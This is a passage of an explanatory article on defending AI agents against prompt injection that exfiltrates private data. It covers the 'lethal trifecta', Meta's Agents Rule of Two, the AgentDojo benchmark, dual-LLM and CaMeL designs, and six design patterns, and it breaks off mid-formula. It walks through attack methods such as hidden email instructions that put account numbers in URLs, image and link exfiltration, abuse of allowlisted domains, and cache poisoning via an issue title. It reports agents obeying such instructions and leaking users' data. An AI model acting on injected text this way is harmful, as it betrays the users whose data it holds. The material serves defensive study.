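# Separating untrusted input, private data and outbound channels in AI agents

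## How an AI agent can be made to leak data

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a user's task. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like search a mailbox, open a web page or send a message. An agent that can read someone's email, files or bank records can save that person a lot of work, but it can also send that data to a stranger. The stranger can cause this without breaking into anything, by putting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, because the model may follow them.

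This kind of theft is possible when an agent is exposed to untrusted input, has access to private data and has an outbound channel. Untrusted input is any content an attacker could have written or altered, and an outbound channel is any action whose content or occurrence an attacker can observe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gave these three conditions their best-known name, the "lethal trifecta", and advised users to avoid the combination. Other people accept it and change the agent. Some keep the model that plans the work away from untrusted text, some label every piece of data and check where it flows, and some train models to resist attacks and put filters around them.

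### The agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop that most agents run. A conversation opens with a system message, in which the developer gives general instructions, and a user message, which states the task. Then:

1. The application sends the model the whole conversation so far, with a description of the available tools.
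2. The model generates either an answer in plain language or a request to call a tool with particular arguments.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the application runs it.
4. The application adds the tool's result to the conversation and goes back to step 1.

The loop ends when the model produces a final answer. The model only produces text. The application controls whether a requested call runs, so a defender can add a check between the request and its execution.

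The weakness is in step 1. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email into one string of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Separators mark where one message stops and the next starts, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model still processes the whole string as one sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

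Engineers have solved this problem in earlier systems by separating commands from data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so a whistle could act as a command. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, says a new signalling standard fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field that expects a name. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as a command.

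Language models have no such fix, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine handles instructions and data separately, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Training and special markings can make it favour some passages over others, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

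### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Willison named the attack that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which described experiments by Riley Goodside. Goodside had told GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison took the name from SQL injection and hoped for a similar fix, with instructions and data as separate inputs.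 By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the models available then.

Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, in which users coax a model past its own restrictions. Willison distinguishes the two in his ongoing series *Prompt injection*. The difference matters here because the user is the victim in a data leak.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, were the first to study that case in depth, and called it indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that the application will process, rather than prompting the model directly. That content can be a web page that a search will retrieve, an email, a code repository, or a snippet that the user copies and pastes. A short instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one. The group demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's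 Bing Chat and on their own test applications, and they foresaw an assistant that reads an attacker's email, looks up personal data and emails it out. Microsoft (2025) notes that even a plain text file can carry the instructions, and that white text on a white background hides them from the user.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a shift from blunt commands, which newer models often ignore, to something closer to a confidence trick. One email from 2025 posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and told the assistant it had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. It worked in half of the tests. The sender is not always a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts that sought local data, as an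 anti-abuse measure, and said it would stop.

### One leak from start to finish

Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise an email from a supplier. The agent can read her mailbox and open web pages.

The model requests the mail-reading tool, the application runs it, and the text of the email is added to the conversation. This text is untrusted input because an outsider wrote it. Most of the email is ordinary business, but one paragraph looks like a processing note for assistants. It contains an instruction to confirm the customer's record before summarising, by opening a web address with her account number added at the end.

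The model does not have the account number yet, so it requests a search of the mailbox. The application runs the search and returns an old bank statement, which brings private data into the model's context.

Next the model requests the web tool and puts the account number in the address. The application sends the request, which serves as the outbound channel. The attacker's server does not need to send back anything useful. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log. The model then writes a good summary of the email, which may be all the user sees.

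Every tool in this example worked as its developer intended, and every call ran with the user's own permissions. The attacker had no access to the mailbox, so they used the agent's access. Security engineers call a program misused this way a confused deputy, and David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. The mailbox holds both strangers' messages and the user's own records, so it met two of the three conditions by itself. The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor guide to how many conditions it meets.

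### Outbound channels

The web request in the example is one channel among many. Willison considers the possibilities almost limitless, but the common ones fall into a few kinds:

- A message. The agent sends an email or a chat post to an account the attacker reads.
- A web request. The data travels in the address, as above. A list of approved sites helps only partly, because many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses.
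- An image loaded from an address. The model's answer includes an image whose source is the attacker's server, with the data in the address. The user's browser requests the image in order to display it, and the data leaves without a click.
- A link the user clicks. This works the same way but needs the user's help. In some chat programs it does not need even that: Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, notes that Slack and Discord fetch any posted link to show a preview.
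- A pull request, which is a proposed change to a code repository. If the repository is public, anyone can read it.
- A write to a shared document. If the attacker can open the document, whatever the agent writes there has already reached him. He can plant instructions in the same document.

An agent can also leak data through which actions it takes, even when the actions contain nothing private. This is called an implicit flow. Microsoft gives the example of a tool whose use an attacker can observe. If an injected instruction makes the agent call the tool only when some private fact is true, the attacker learns one bit of information from whether the call happens. This leaks data slowly, but a check that only looks for private data inside messages will miss it.

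### What the attacker controls

Most proposed defences share a threat model, a set of assumptions about whom to trust and what an attacker can do. In their version, Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the developer's instructions, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The attacker can alter some of the data that tools fetch and observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot see the text going into and out of the model. For example, a search of a company database returns confidential data that the agent can trust, while a search of the public web returns public data that it cannot trust, and outsiders may be able to see the web search itself.

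These assumptions leave out some dangers, such as a dishonest user or a tool with malicious code. Wang and colleagues found that most researchers treat training data and the document collections that agents consult as safe, though some allow for attackers who tamper with either. Even without an attacker, a model can misread a request and send data to the wrong person.

In this threat model, an attacker can target the agent's control flow, which is the set of actions that run and their order, or its data flow, which is the values passed into those actions. The supplier's email changed the control flow by adding a search and a web request to a task that only required the agent to read and summarise one email.

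Costa and colleagues use a simpler task to show how a designer can protect control flow. A user wants her three latest emails sent to a colleague on Slack. Her request alone determines the steps, which are to read three emails and then message that colleague. The emails supply only the body of the message. If the planner (the model or program that chooses the tool calls) never sees the emails' text, an instruction injected into them cannot add a step or change the recipient.

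Even when an injected instruction can't change which actions an agent takes, it can corrupt the data those actions use. If a user asks for a summary of their emails, an instruction in one of them could make the summary come out empty. The damage is worse when the corrupted data determines where something is sent. If a user asks the agent to invite a person to Slack using the address on her website, anyone who can edit the website can choose who gets the invitation, even though the agent performs the right actions in the right order.

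For some tasks, the planner cannot fix the sequence of tool calls in advance. If a user says "check my last three emails for a meeting request, and create the event if there is one", the correct actions depend on what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and final answers would solve it in every possible state of the data. A planner could in principle write that sequence down before reading anything. Otherwise, the task is data-dependent, and something the agent reads has to influence what it does next.

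### The AgentDojo benchmark

Much of the evidence about attacks and defences comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It has four environments containing dummy data, such as emails and bank transactions, and 74 tools for reading and changing that data. Its user tasks are legitimate requests, and its injection tasks are attackers' goals. The table gives the original user tasks with examples of attackers' goals. Its data-dependent counts are derived from percentages that Costa and colleagues worked out by hand.

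| Environment | User tasks | Data-dependent | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 2 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 9 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 2 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 7 | Transfer as much money as possible |

That makes 97 user tasks. The first version had 27 injection tasks, 6 of them in the Workspace environment. The US AI Safety Institute's edition of the benchmark, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, added new ones about stealing data in bulk from Workspace, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* now lists 14 injection tasks for that environment. Costa and colleagues count 36 injection tasks in all.

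Each test pairs one user task with one injection task from the same environment. The first version had 629 such pairs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900. The benchmark places the attacker's text inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, where the agent will find it if it does the user task properly. Afterwards, a fixed program checks the state of the environment, for example whether the right event is in the calendar or whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge.

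Researchers measure the task completion rate, the share of user tasks the agent finishes correctly, both with and without attacks. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Many attackers' goals are unwanted bookings, payments or deletions, so this rate does not measure how often data leaks.

The benchmark's automatic scoring is also sometimes wrong. Costa and colleagues checked by hand the 160 attacks it had counted as successful against an undefended agent, and accepted 152. Some of the cases they rejected across their tests were attacks counted as successful even though a defence had blocked the attacker's action.

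AgentDojo is still widely used, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models on it. But a low attack success rate means only that the attacks in that test mostly failed. Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that it is easy to build a defence that stops any given attack, and they designed the benchmark so that researchers could add new attacks aimed at a specific defence. Many published scores nevertheless come from one stock attack, a message telling the agent that something important must happen before the user's task. Only 20 of the 97 user tasks are data-dependent, meaning that the agent has to read data before deciding what to do, so a defence that keeps the planner from reading any data loses less usefulness on this benchmark than it would in a job that requires such reading.

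## The case for never combining all three conditions

Willison advises against combining all three conditions because he assumes that some injections will always get through. Developers can train a model to resist injections and filter its input, but a model doesn't behave the same way every time, and an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. The defender should therefore limit what the agent can do. If the agent can't reach private data, or can't send anything out, an attacker who fools the model completely still can't steal that data.

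Companies sell filters, often called guardrails, that they say catch about 95% of attacks. Willison considers 95% a failing grade in web security, and he has since said the same of 99%. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 emails then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 100 emails cost almost nothing. Attackers can also change their wording after each failure, which is how researchers beat 12 published defences in one study. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) took that study as strong support for never combining all three conditions.

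Newer models are harder to fool. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get secrets out of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and every attempt failed. He still would not deploy a system in which one injection could do irreversible damage. Even if all attackers were like the participants, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 2,000 per attempt, and a better attacker might succeed more often.

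Leaks cannot be undone. According to UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, restoring a saved checkpoint can repair files that an agent has damaged, but it can't take back a secret key that the agent has sent to a stranger.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this advice into a design rule. It lists three properties:

- Property A: the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs".
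- Property B: it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- Property C: it "can change state or communicate externally".

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. A session lasts as long as the model keeps the same context, so restarting with an empty context begins a new session. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not work on its own. At a minimum it needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

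Properties B and C are wider than Willison's conditions. B includes sensitive systems, such as a company's production servers, even when they hold no private data. C includes any change of state, such as deleting a file or paying an invoice, whether or not an outsider can observe it. Willison welcomed the wider version because his three conditions only describe data theft, and an injected agent with tools can do worse harm. The wider rule also forbids an assistant that reads both strangers' emails and private ones from deleting a message without supervision, even though deleting it sends no data to anyone.

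Meta borrowed the name from Google's Chrome browser. Since 2019, the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has included a rule that programmers should pick no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison notes that the Chrome security team generally refuses new features that combine all three. A reviewer can apply this kind of rule without finding a particular bug.

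### The rule applied to four agents

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new messages, looks things up in the user's mailbox and sends replies. A spam email tells it to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The bot has all three properties, so the attack works. Meta gives three ways to prevent it:

- Keep B and C. The bot only processes emails from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the attacker's email never reaches the model.
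- Keep A and C. The bot has no sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment. The injection may work, but there is nothing to steal.
- Keep A and B. The bot reads everything, but it can only send new emails to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The first version ignores anyone the user doesn't already know. The second can't read the user's real mailbox, so it isn't much use as an email assistant. The third is the realistic choice for most people.

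One of the three other imaginary agents Meta describes is a travel assistant. It searches the web and holds the personal details it needs to make bookings, so it has A and B. The developer restricts C by requiring the user to confirm every reservation or payment. The assistant can also open only web addresses that a trusted source has returned, never ones it has built itself. This second restriction would have stopped the leak through the supplier's email.

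A research assistant needs to fill in forms and visit any site, so it handles untrusted input and can send data out. Its browser runs in a sandbox, which limits what the browser can reach, and starts without saved session data, so it isn't logged in to the user's accounts. The developer limits the private information the assistant gets beyond the user's first prompt and tells the user how their data might be shared. Anything the user types into that prompt can still leak.

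The last agent writes and runs code across a company's internal systems. It has B and C, and because the company wants it to work quickly, people rarely step in. The developer restricts A by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and staff can review material the filter wrongly blocked.

Each of these designs restricts a property without removing it completely. Email-Bot still sends emails and the travel assistant still makes web requests. The developer restricts the property until an attacker should no longer be able to use it, so the protection depends on how well the restrictions work.

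An agent can also move from one pair of properties to another during a session. It might start with A and C, browsing the open web without access to private data. Before the agent opens the company's internal systems, the application turns off its external communication. An injection in a web page that remains in the model's context may still steer the agent, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds. Meta calls this a one-way switch. If the application turned communication back on, the agent could have both the attacker's instructions and the private data in its context, along with a way to send the data out. Read strictly, the rule also stops the agent from changing anything in the internal systems after the switch, because property C includes such changes.

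### Filtering input by author

Untrusted input is hard to remove from public code repositories, because any stranger can file an issue (a bug report or request) that a coding agent may later read. GitHub's system for running agents on repositories, Agentic Workflows, ranks content by how far the repository's maintainers have vouched for it, as GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains. Code that a maintainer has merged ranks highest, followed by content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors, then from people with no history there. The maintainer sets a minimum level, and the system removes everything below it before it reaches the agent. On public repositories, GitHub automatically sets the minimum at owners, members and collaborators.

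A maintainer can let a stranger's issue through by adding a label or, if the workflow allows it, a thumbs-up. The workflow then relies on the maintainer's judgment of the text instead of trust in its author.

GitHub (2025) offers a simpler filter in its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to agents. The filter hides public content written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code.

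Filtering works best when the agent doesn't need input from strangers. An agent that sorts new bug reports needs that input, and GitHub Next suggests a lower minimum for that job, which lets in reports that no maintainer has checked. The filter also relies on the author's account, so it will pass anything an attacker writes from a maintainer's stolen account.

Willison thinks untrusted input is difficult to remove because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. He describes an attack in which a customer's support email automatically became a ticket in a company's own tracking system. When a developer asked a coding agent to look at the ticket, the agent read the attacker's instructions in it.

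### Keeping private data away from the agent

A coding agent often needs secrets, such as passwords or access keys, for only part of a job. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in the cloud, it starts with a setup phase that can use secrets and download software. The system deletes the secrets before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional sandbox for the commands it runs. By default those commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials, so Anthropic tells users to list the ones they want to protect. The sandbox can block a credential or mask it. Masking gives the command a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value when a request goes to an approved site. The agent can then use a key without seeing it. But masking protects only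 the key, so an agent that uses a masked key to open a private repository can still read the code inside.

When an agent needs to see real credentials, Willison recommends giving it keys to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief can't do much with them.

The task often determines which condition cannot be removed. An agent that reviews a stranger's pull request has to read untrusted text, so the UT Austin slides suggest running it with either no readable secrets or no network access.

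### Closing outbound channels

Willison thinks the outbound channel is usually the easiest condition to remove without making the agent much less useful. Codex has no network access by default. On the user's own computer, the operating system enforces this on the commands Codex runs, so persuading the model does not lift the restriction. Codex can still search the web, but it normally gets results from a stored index instead of live pages.

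ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode works in a similar way. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, and turns off deep research and agent mode, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that no live web requests leave OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives no requests to log. Injections can still reach ChatGPT and make an answer wrong. OpenAI intends the setting for people who handle sensitive data and accept the lost features. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised the setting but took its existence to imply that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect users from a determined attacker.

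Many coding agents need some network access to download software packages. Developers usually limit this access with an allowlist of sites the agent may contact. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and its allowlist starts empty when the user turns it on. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has a firewall that is on by default and allows common package sites, though GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's own staff use Codex with a list of expected sites and have to approve unfamiliar ones.

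An allowlist only helps if attackers can't collect data from the sites on it. In January 2026 Willison reported two failures of this kind:

- Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could contact only listed sites, and one of them was Anthropic's own. Researchers at PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files to that site with an attacker's access key, which put the files in the attacker's account.
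- Superhuman's email assistant could load images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. An injected email made it submit the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form.

In both cases the site was reputable. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let stolen data out, and github.com is on the preset list of common sites in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Codex users can also restrict the agent to requests that only fetch data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but an agent can still put private data in the URL it fetches.

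Anthropic tried to close that gap in its Claude chat application with a rule like the one for Meta's travel assistant. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it or a web search had returned it. An exception let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used the exception. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and a message asking AI assistants to find their user's profile by spelling out the name. Claude followed the links one letter at a time, and the site recorded the user's name, home city and employer. The data leaked through Claude's choice of links, not through addresses it had constructed, which makes this an implicit flow. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

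Another option is to leave the channel open but restrict who can receive the data. OpenAI advises administrators who use Lockdown Mode to let an app write only when they are confident that only people they trust will see the result. GitHub's Agentic Workflows restrict the kind of output instead. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes an agent that has read-only permissions and makes changes through declared types of operation, such as creating an issue. Restricting the kind of output does not by itself determine who will read it, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) acknowledges that an injected agent could hide secrets in a public issue or comment.

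Even an email to the user can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to the user's inbox without approval. In May 2026 Willison reported that an injection could put an external image in such an email, leaking data when the user opened the email.

### Harm without private data

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "Safe". In the Hacker News discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent that processes untrusted input and can change state or communicate externally can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems, because an attacker can use it to change things. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

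One of Meta's authors agreed that the label was wrong, and Meta changed it to "lower risk". The author described the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the worst results of prompt injection, not as sufficient security. The author also pointed out that property B covers every sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change things only where it doesn't matter much, such as inside a tight sandbox.

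It can be hard to tell which systems are sensitive. The developers of Cline, a coding agent, used an AI agent to sort the issues filed in their public repository. It could run commands but had no access to the keys they used to publish new versions. Adnan Khan found that a malicious issue title could make the agent run code that tampered with a cache of stored files. A nightly job that had the publishing keys used the same cache, so an attacker could use the tampered files to steal the keys. Cline's developers did not fix the problem promptly after Khan reported it, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version of the software. The sorting agent seemed to have only A and C. By Meta's definition the shared cache gave it B as well, but to see this the developers would have had to notice that the nightly job used the same cache.

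Meta also accepts that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes by the agent or false statements in its answers, and that it can fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Some popular uses don't fit the rule, such as a background agent that would have to keep stopping for approval. For these, Meta is researching whether other AI agents could do the supervising. The protection would then depend again on a model recognising an attack, which the rule was meant to avoid.

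### Tools that users combine themselves

A developer who designs a whole agent can decide which condition to remove. But MCP lets users connect tools from different makers, and tools that are harmless alone can together meet all three conditions. Vendors have usually fixed leaks in their own products by closing the outbound channel. Willison says they can't do this for tools that users combine themselves, so those users have to avoid combining all three conditions.

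A single connection can combine all three conditions. The MCP server for Supabase, a database service, could read customers' support messages and private tables, and could write replies that customers would see. Supabase recommends a read-only setting, which prevents the server from writing replies, but Willison wants the documentation to be much more explicit about the danger.

Meta warns that blindly connecting an agent to new tools "can be a recipe for disaster". It suggests that tools declare which of the three properties they involve, so that an application can block a call or ask for approval. Codex similarly asks for approval whenever a tool's description marks an action as destructive. This works only if the tool's maker has described it accurately.

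Claude Code's sandbox does not cover MCP servers, and neither does the firewall on GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. In company workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off connected apps, so an administrator has to judge the risk of each one.

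## The case for a planner that never reads untrusted text

A rule against combining all three conditions forces an assistant like Meta's Email-Bot to lose some of its abilities or have a person check its replies. Some researchers would instead let the agent keep all three, provided that untrusted text can never determine its actions. They split the agent into a planner, which never reads anything a stranger could have written, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but can't call tools. Even if an injection completely compromises the quarantined model, that model can't send an email or open a web page.

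### The dual-LLM design

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this division two years before he named the lethal trifecta. (LLM stands for large language model.) His design also has a controller, an ordinary program that runs the tools and passes data between the two models. The planner refers to each piece of data by a name, such as `$VAR1`, and never sees its contents. Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email:

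1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the latest email and call it `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller puts the text of the email into a prompt, sends the prompt to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. It tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
5. The planner tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

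If the text is the supplier's email from the earlier example, the quarantined model may try to follow the hidden instruction to leak the user's account number, but it has neither the number nor any tools. The planner could find the number and send it out, but it never receives the instruction.

The attacker controls the quarantined model's summary. If the model reads private data alongside the untrusted text, the summary could leak that data through an image or a link. Willison would therefore forbid such a model from producing either. The attacker could still use the summary to persuade the user to copy a block of scrambled text into the attacker's website.

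Some answers are safe to show the planner. If the quarantined model only has to sort an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer exactly matches one of them before passing it on.

Willison called his own design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. It also assumes the user's request is trustworthy, but a user who pastes text from an attacker's web page into the request gives that text straight to the planner.

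### How CaMeL works

The dual-LLM design protects the agent's control flow, but not its data flow. An instruction in a document can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's email address instead of a colleague's. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and built CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to fix it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted the criticism and called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

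CaMeL keeps the two models and adds checks on the data. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It then writes a program in a restricted version of Python, which sets out which tools to call, in what order, and where each result goes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which has to return a particular type of value, such as an email address.
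3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). A value derived from other values inherits their tags. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities.
4. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

A policy is a short Python function written for one tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that changes a password, whose policy denies the call unless the new password came from the user. Tags can be detailed. For example, a calendar event's tags might list the user and the people invited as its readers, and mark its description as trusted only if the user wrote it.

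The planner finishes its program before any tool runs, so it has to know what format each tool's results will take. To test CaMeL, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The arrangement helps privacy because neither the planner nor the company that hosts it ever sees the user's data. A smaller model on the user's own computer could do the quarantined model's work.

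Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch, no matter how easily the quarantined model is fooled. Data-flow protection is less certain because it depends on the interpreter tagging every value correctly. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found flows that the interpreter misses.

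### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL's designers use the example of a user who asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's email address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The planner's program would look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
doc_name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
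address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has managed to put instructions in the notes. The table shows what those instructions could achieve.

| What the attacker tries | Dual-LLM design | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Add a step, such as forwarding the mailbox | Fails, because the planner never reads the notes | Fails, because the planner never reads the notes |
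| Replace Bob's address with the attacker's | The document goes to the attacker | The address comes from untrusted notes, so the policy blocks the email or asks the user |
| Replace the document's name with that of a confidential file | Bob receives the confidential file | The policy blocks the email if Bob is not one of the file's permitted readers |

The tags alone can't distinguish a false address from the real one, because both come from the notes. If Bob is on the user's list of trusted addresses, his real address passes and the attacker's address triggers a question to the user. If Bob is a new contact, the user gets a question either way and has to notice whether the address is Bob's. The check on readers also doesn't stop the attacker from making the agent send Bob the wrong document, if Bob is allowed to read that document.

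CaMeL's designers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may stop reading them. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, as the dual-LLM design does. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so a summary could repeat an attacker's instruction to the user, who might then carry it out.

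### Six design patterns

CaMeL is meant for a general-purpose assistant. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that any general-purpose agent can be reliably secure while it depends on current language models. They ask what narrower agents developers can safely build. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title about their paper, assumes that an attacker who gets any text in front of a model controls everything the model does next.

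The paper describes six patterns, each of which gives up some tasks:

- Action selector. The model turns the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions, and never sees what the actions return. A customer service bot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. This rules out tasks that require the model to read something, such as finding all the tax documents in a folder. It also rules out requests that the developer didn't anticipate.
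- Plan then execute. The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data, and nothing it reads can add to the list. As with the three emails sent to a colleague on Slack, an injection can corrupt the message but can't change who receives it. This rules out tasks in which later steps depend on earlier results. For example, a database assistant can no longer look at its first results, decide that they don't answer the question and run another query.
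- Map-reduce. A separate model reads each document and gives an answer too narrow to contain an instruction, such as yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. If the task is to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, a malicious file can only get itself mistaken for an invoice. This rules out tasks that the agent can't split into one narrow question per document.
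- Dual LLM. The planner handles untrusted data only by name, as in Willison's design. This rules out tasks in which the planner has to understand a text in order to decide what to do next.
- Code then execute. The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL. A program can contain loops and conditions, so it covers more tasks than a fixed list of calls, but the planner still has to foresee every step.
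- Context minimisation. The system deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose. This protects against a dishonest user, or an honest one who has pasted in an attacker's text. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slips in an instruction to offer a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database query, deletes the request and writes its answer from the results alone. This rules out answers that depend on details the query left out.

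A more specific plan gives more protection. An agent that tidies a user's files might commit to using only the search and move commands. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, because the plan fixed the commands but not the files.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little from planning in advance, since strangers' emails shouldn't be choosing its actions anyway. But planning in advance doesn't always stop a leak. Suppose the user says "reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting". The correct plan is to read the email, search the mailbox and reply to the sender. If the sender is an attacker, hidden text in the email can make the agent search for more sensitive information and include it in the reply, encoded in invisible characters. The agent still follows its plan, and a careful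 user who checks the draft may see nothing wrong. A policy on who may read the private emails could block the reply, but it would also block an honest reply that drew on the same emails, unless someone approved an exception.

Coding agents face a similar trade-off when they use documentation written by strangers. The paper suggests that a quarantined model could convert the documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent would then lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. Willison wonders whether even 30 characters are safe, because an inventive attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into a function's name.

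### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call when the program makes it. This can be too late, as Nikolaou and colleagues show with an agent that handles alerts for a company's security team. One rule requires the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the planner leaves out the approval step, the program fails only when it reaches the disconnection, after a long and possibly expensive analysis. Another rule requires the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. No single call breaks this rule, so a check on individual calls can't enforce it.

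Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of every point the program can reach and every move between those points. Each point carries facts such as which tool the program is calling and whether the arguments come from untrusted data. A model checker, which is software that searches all the paths through such a map, then tests the rules. The rules are in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually". For example, the rule that direct messages may only go to trusted recipients is:

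AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

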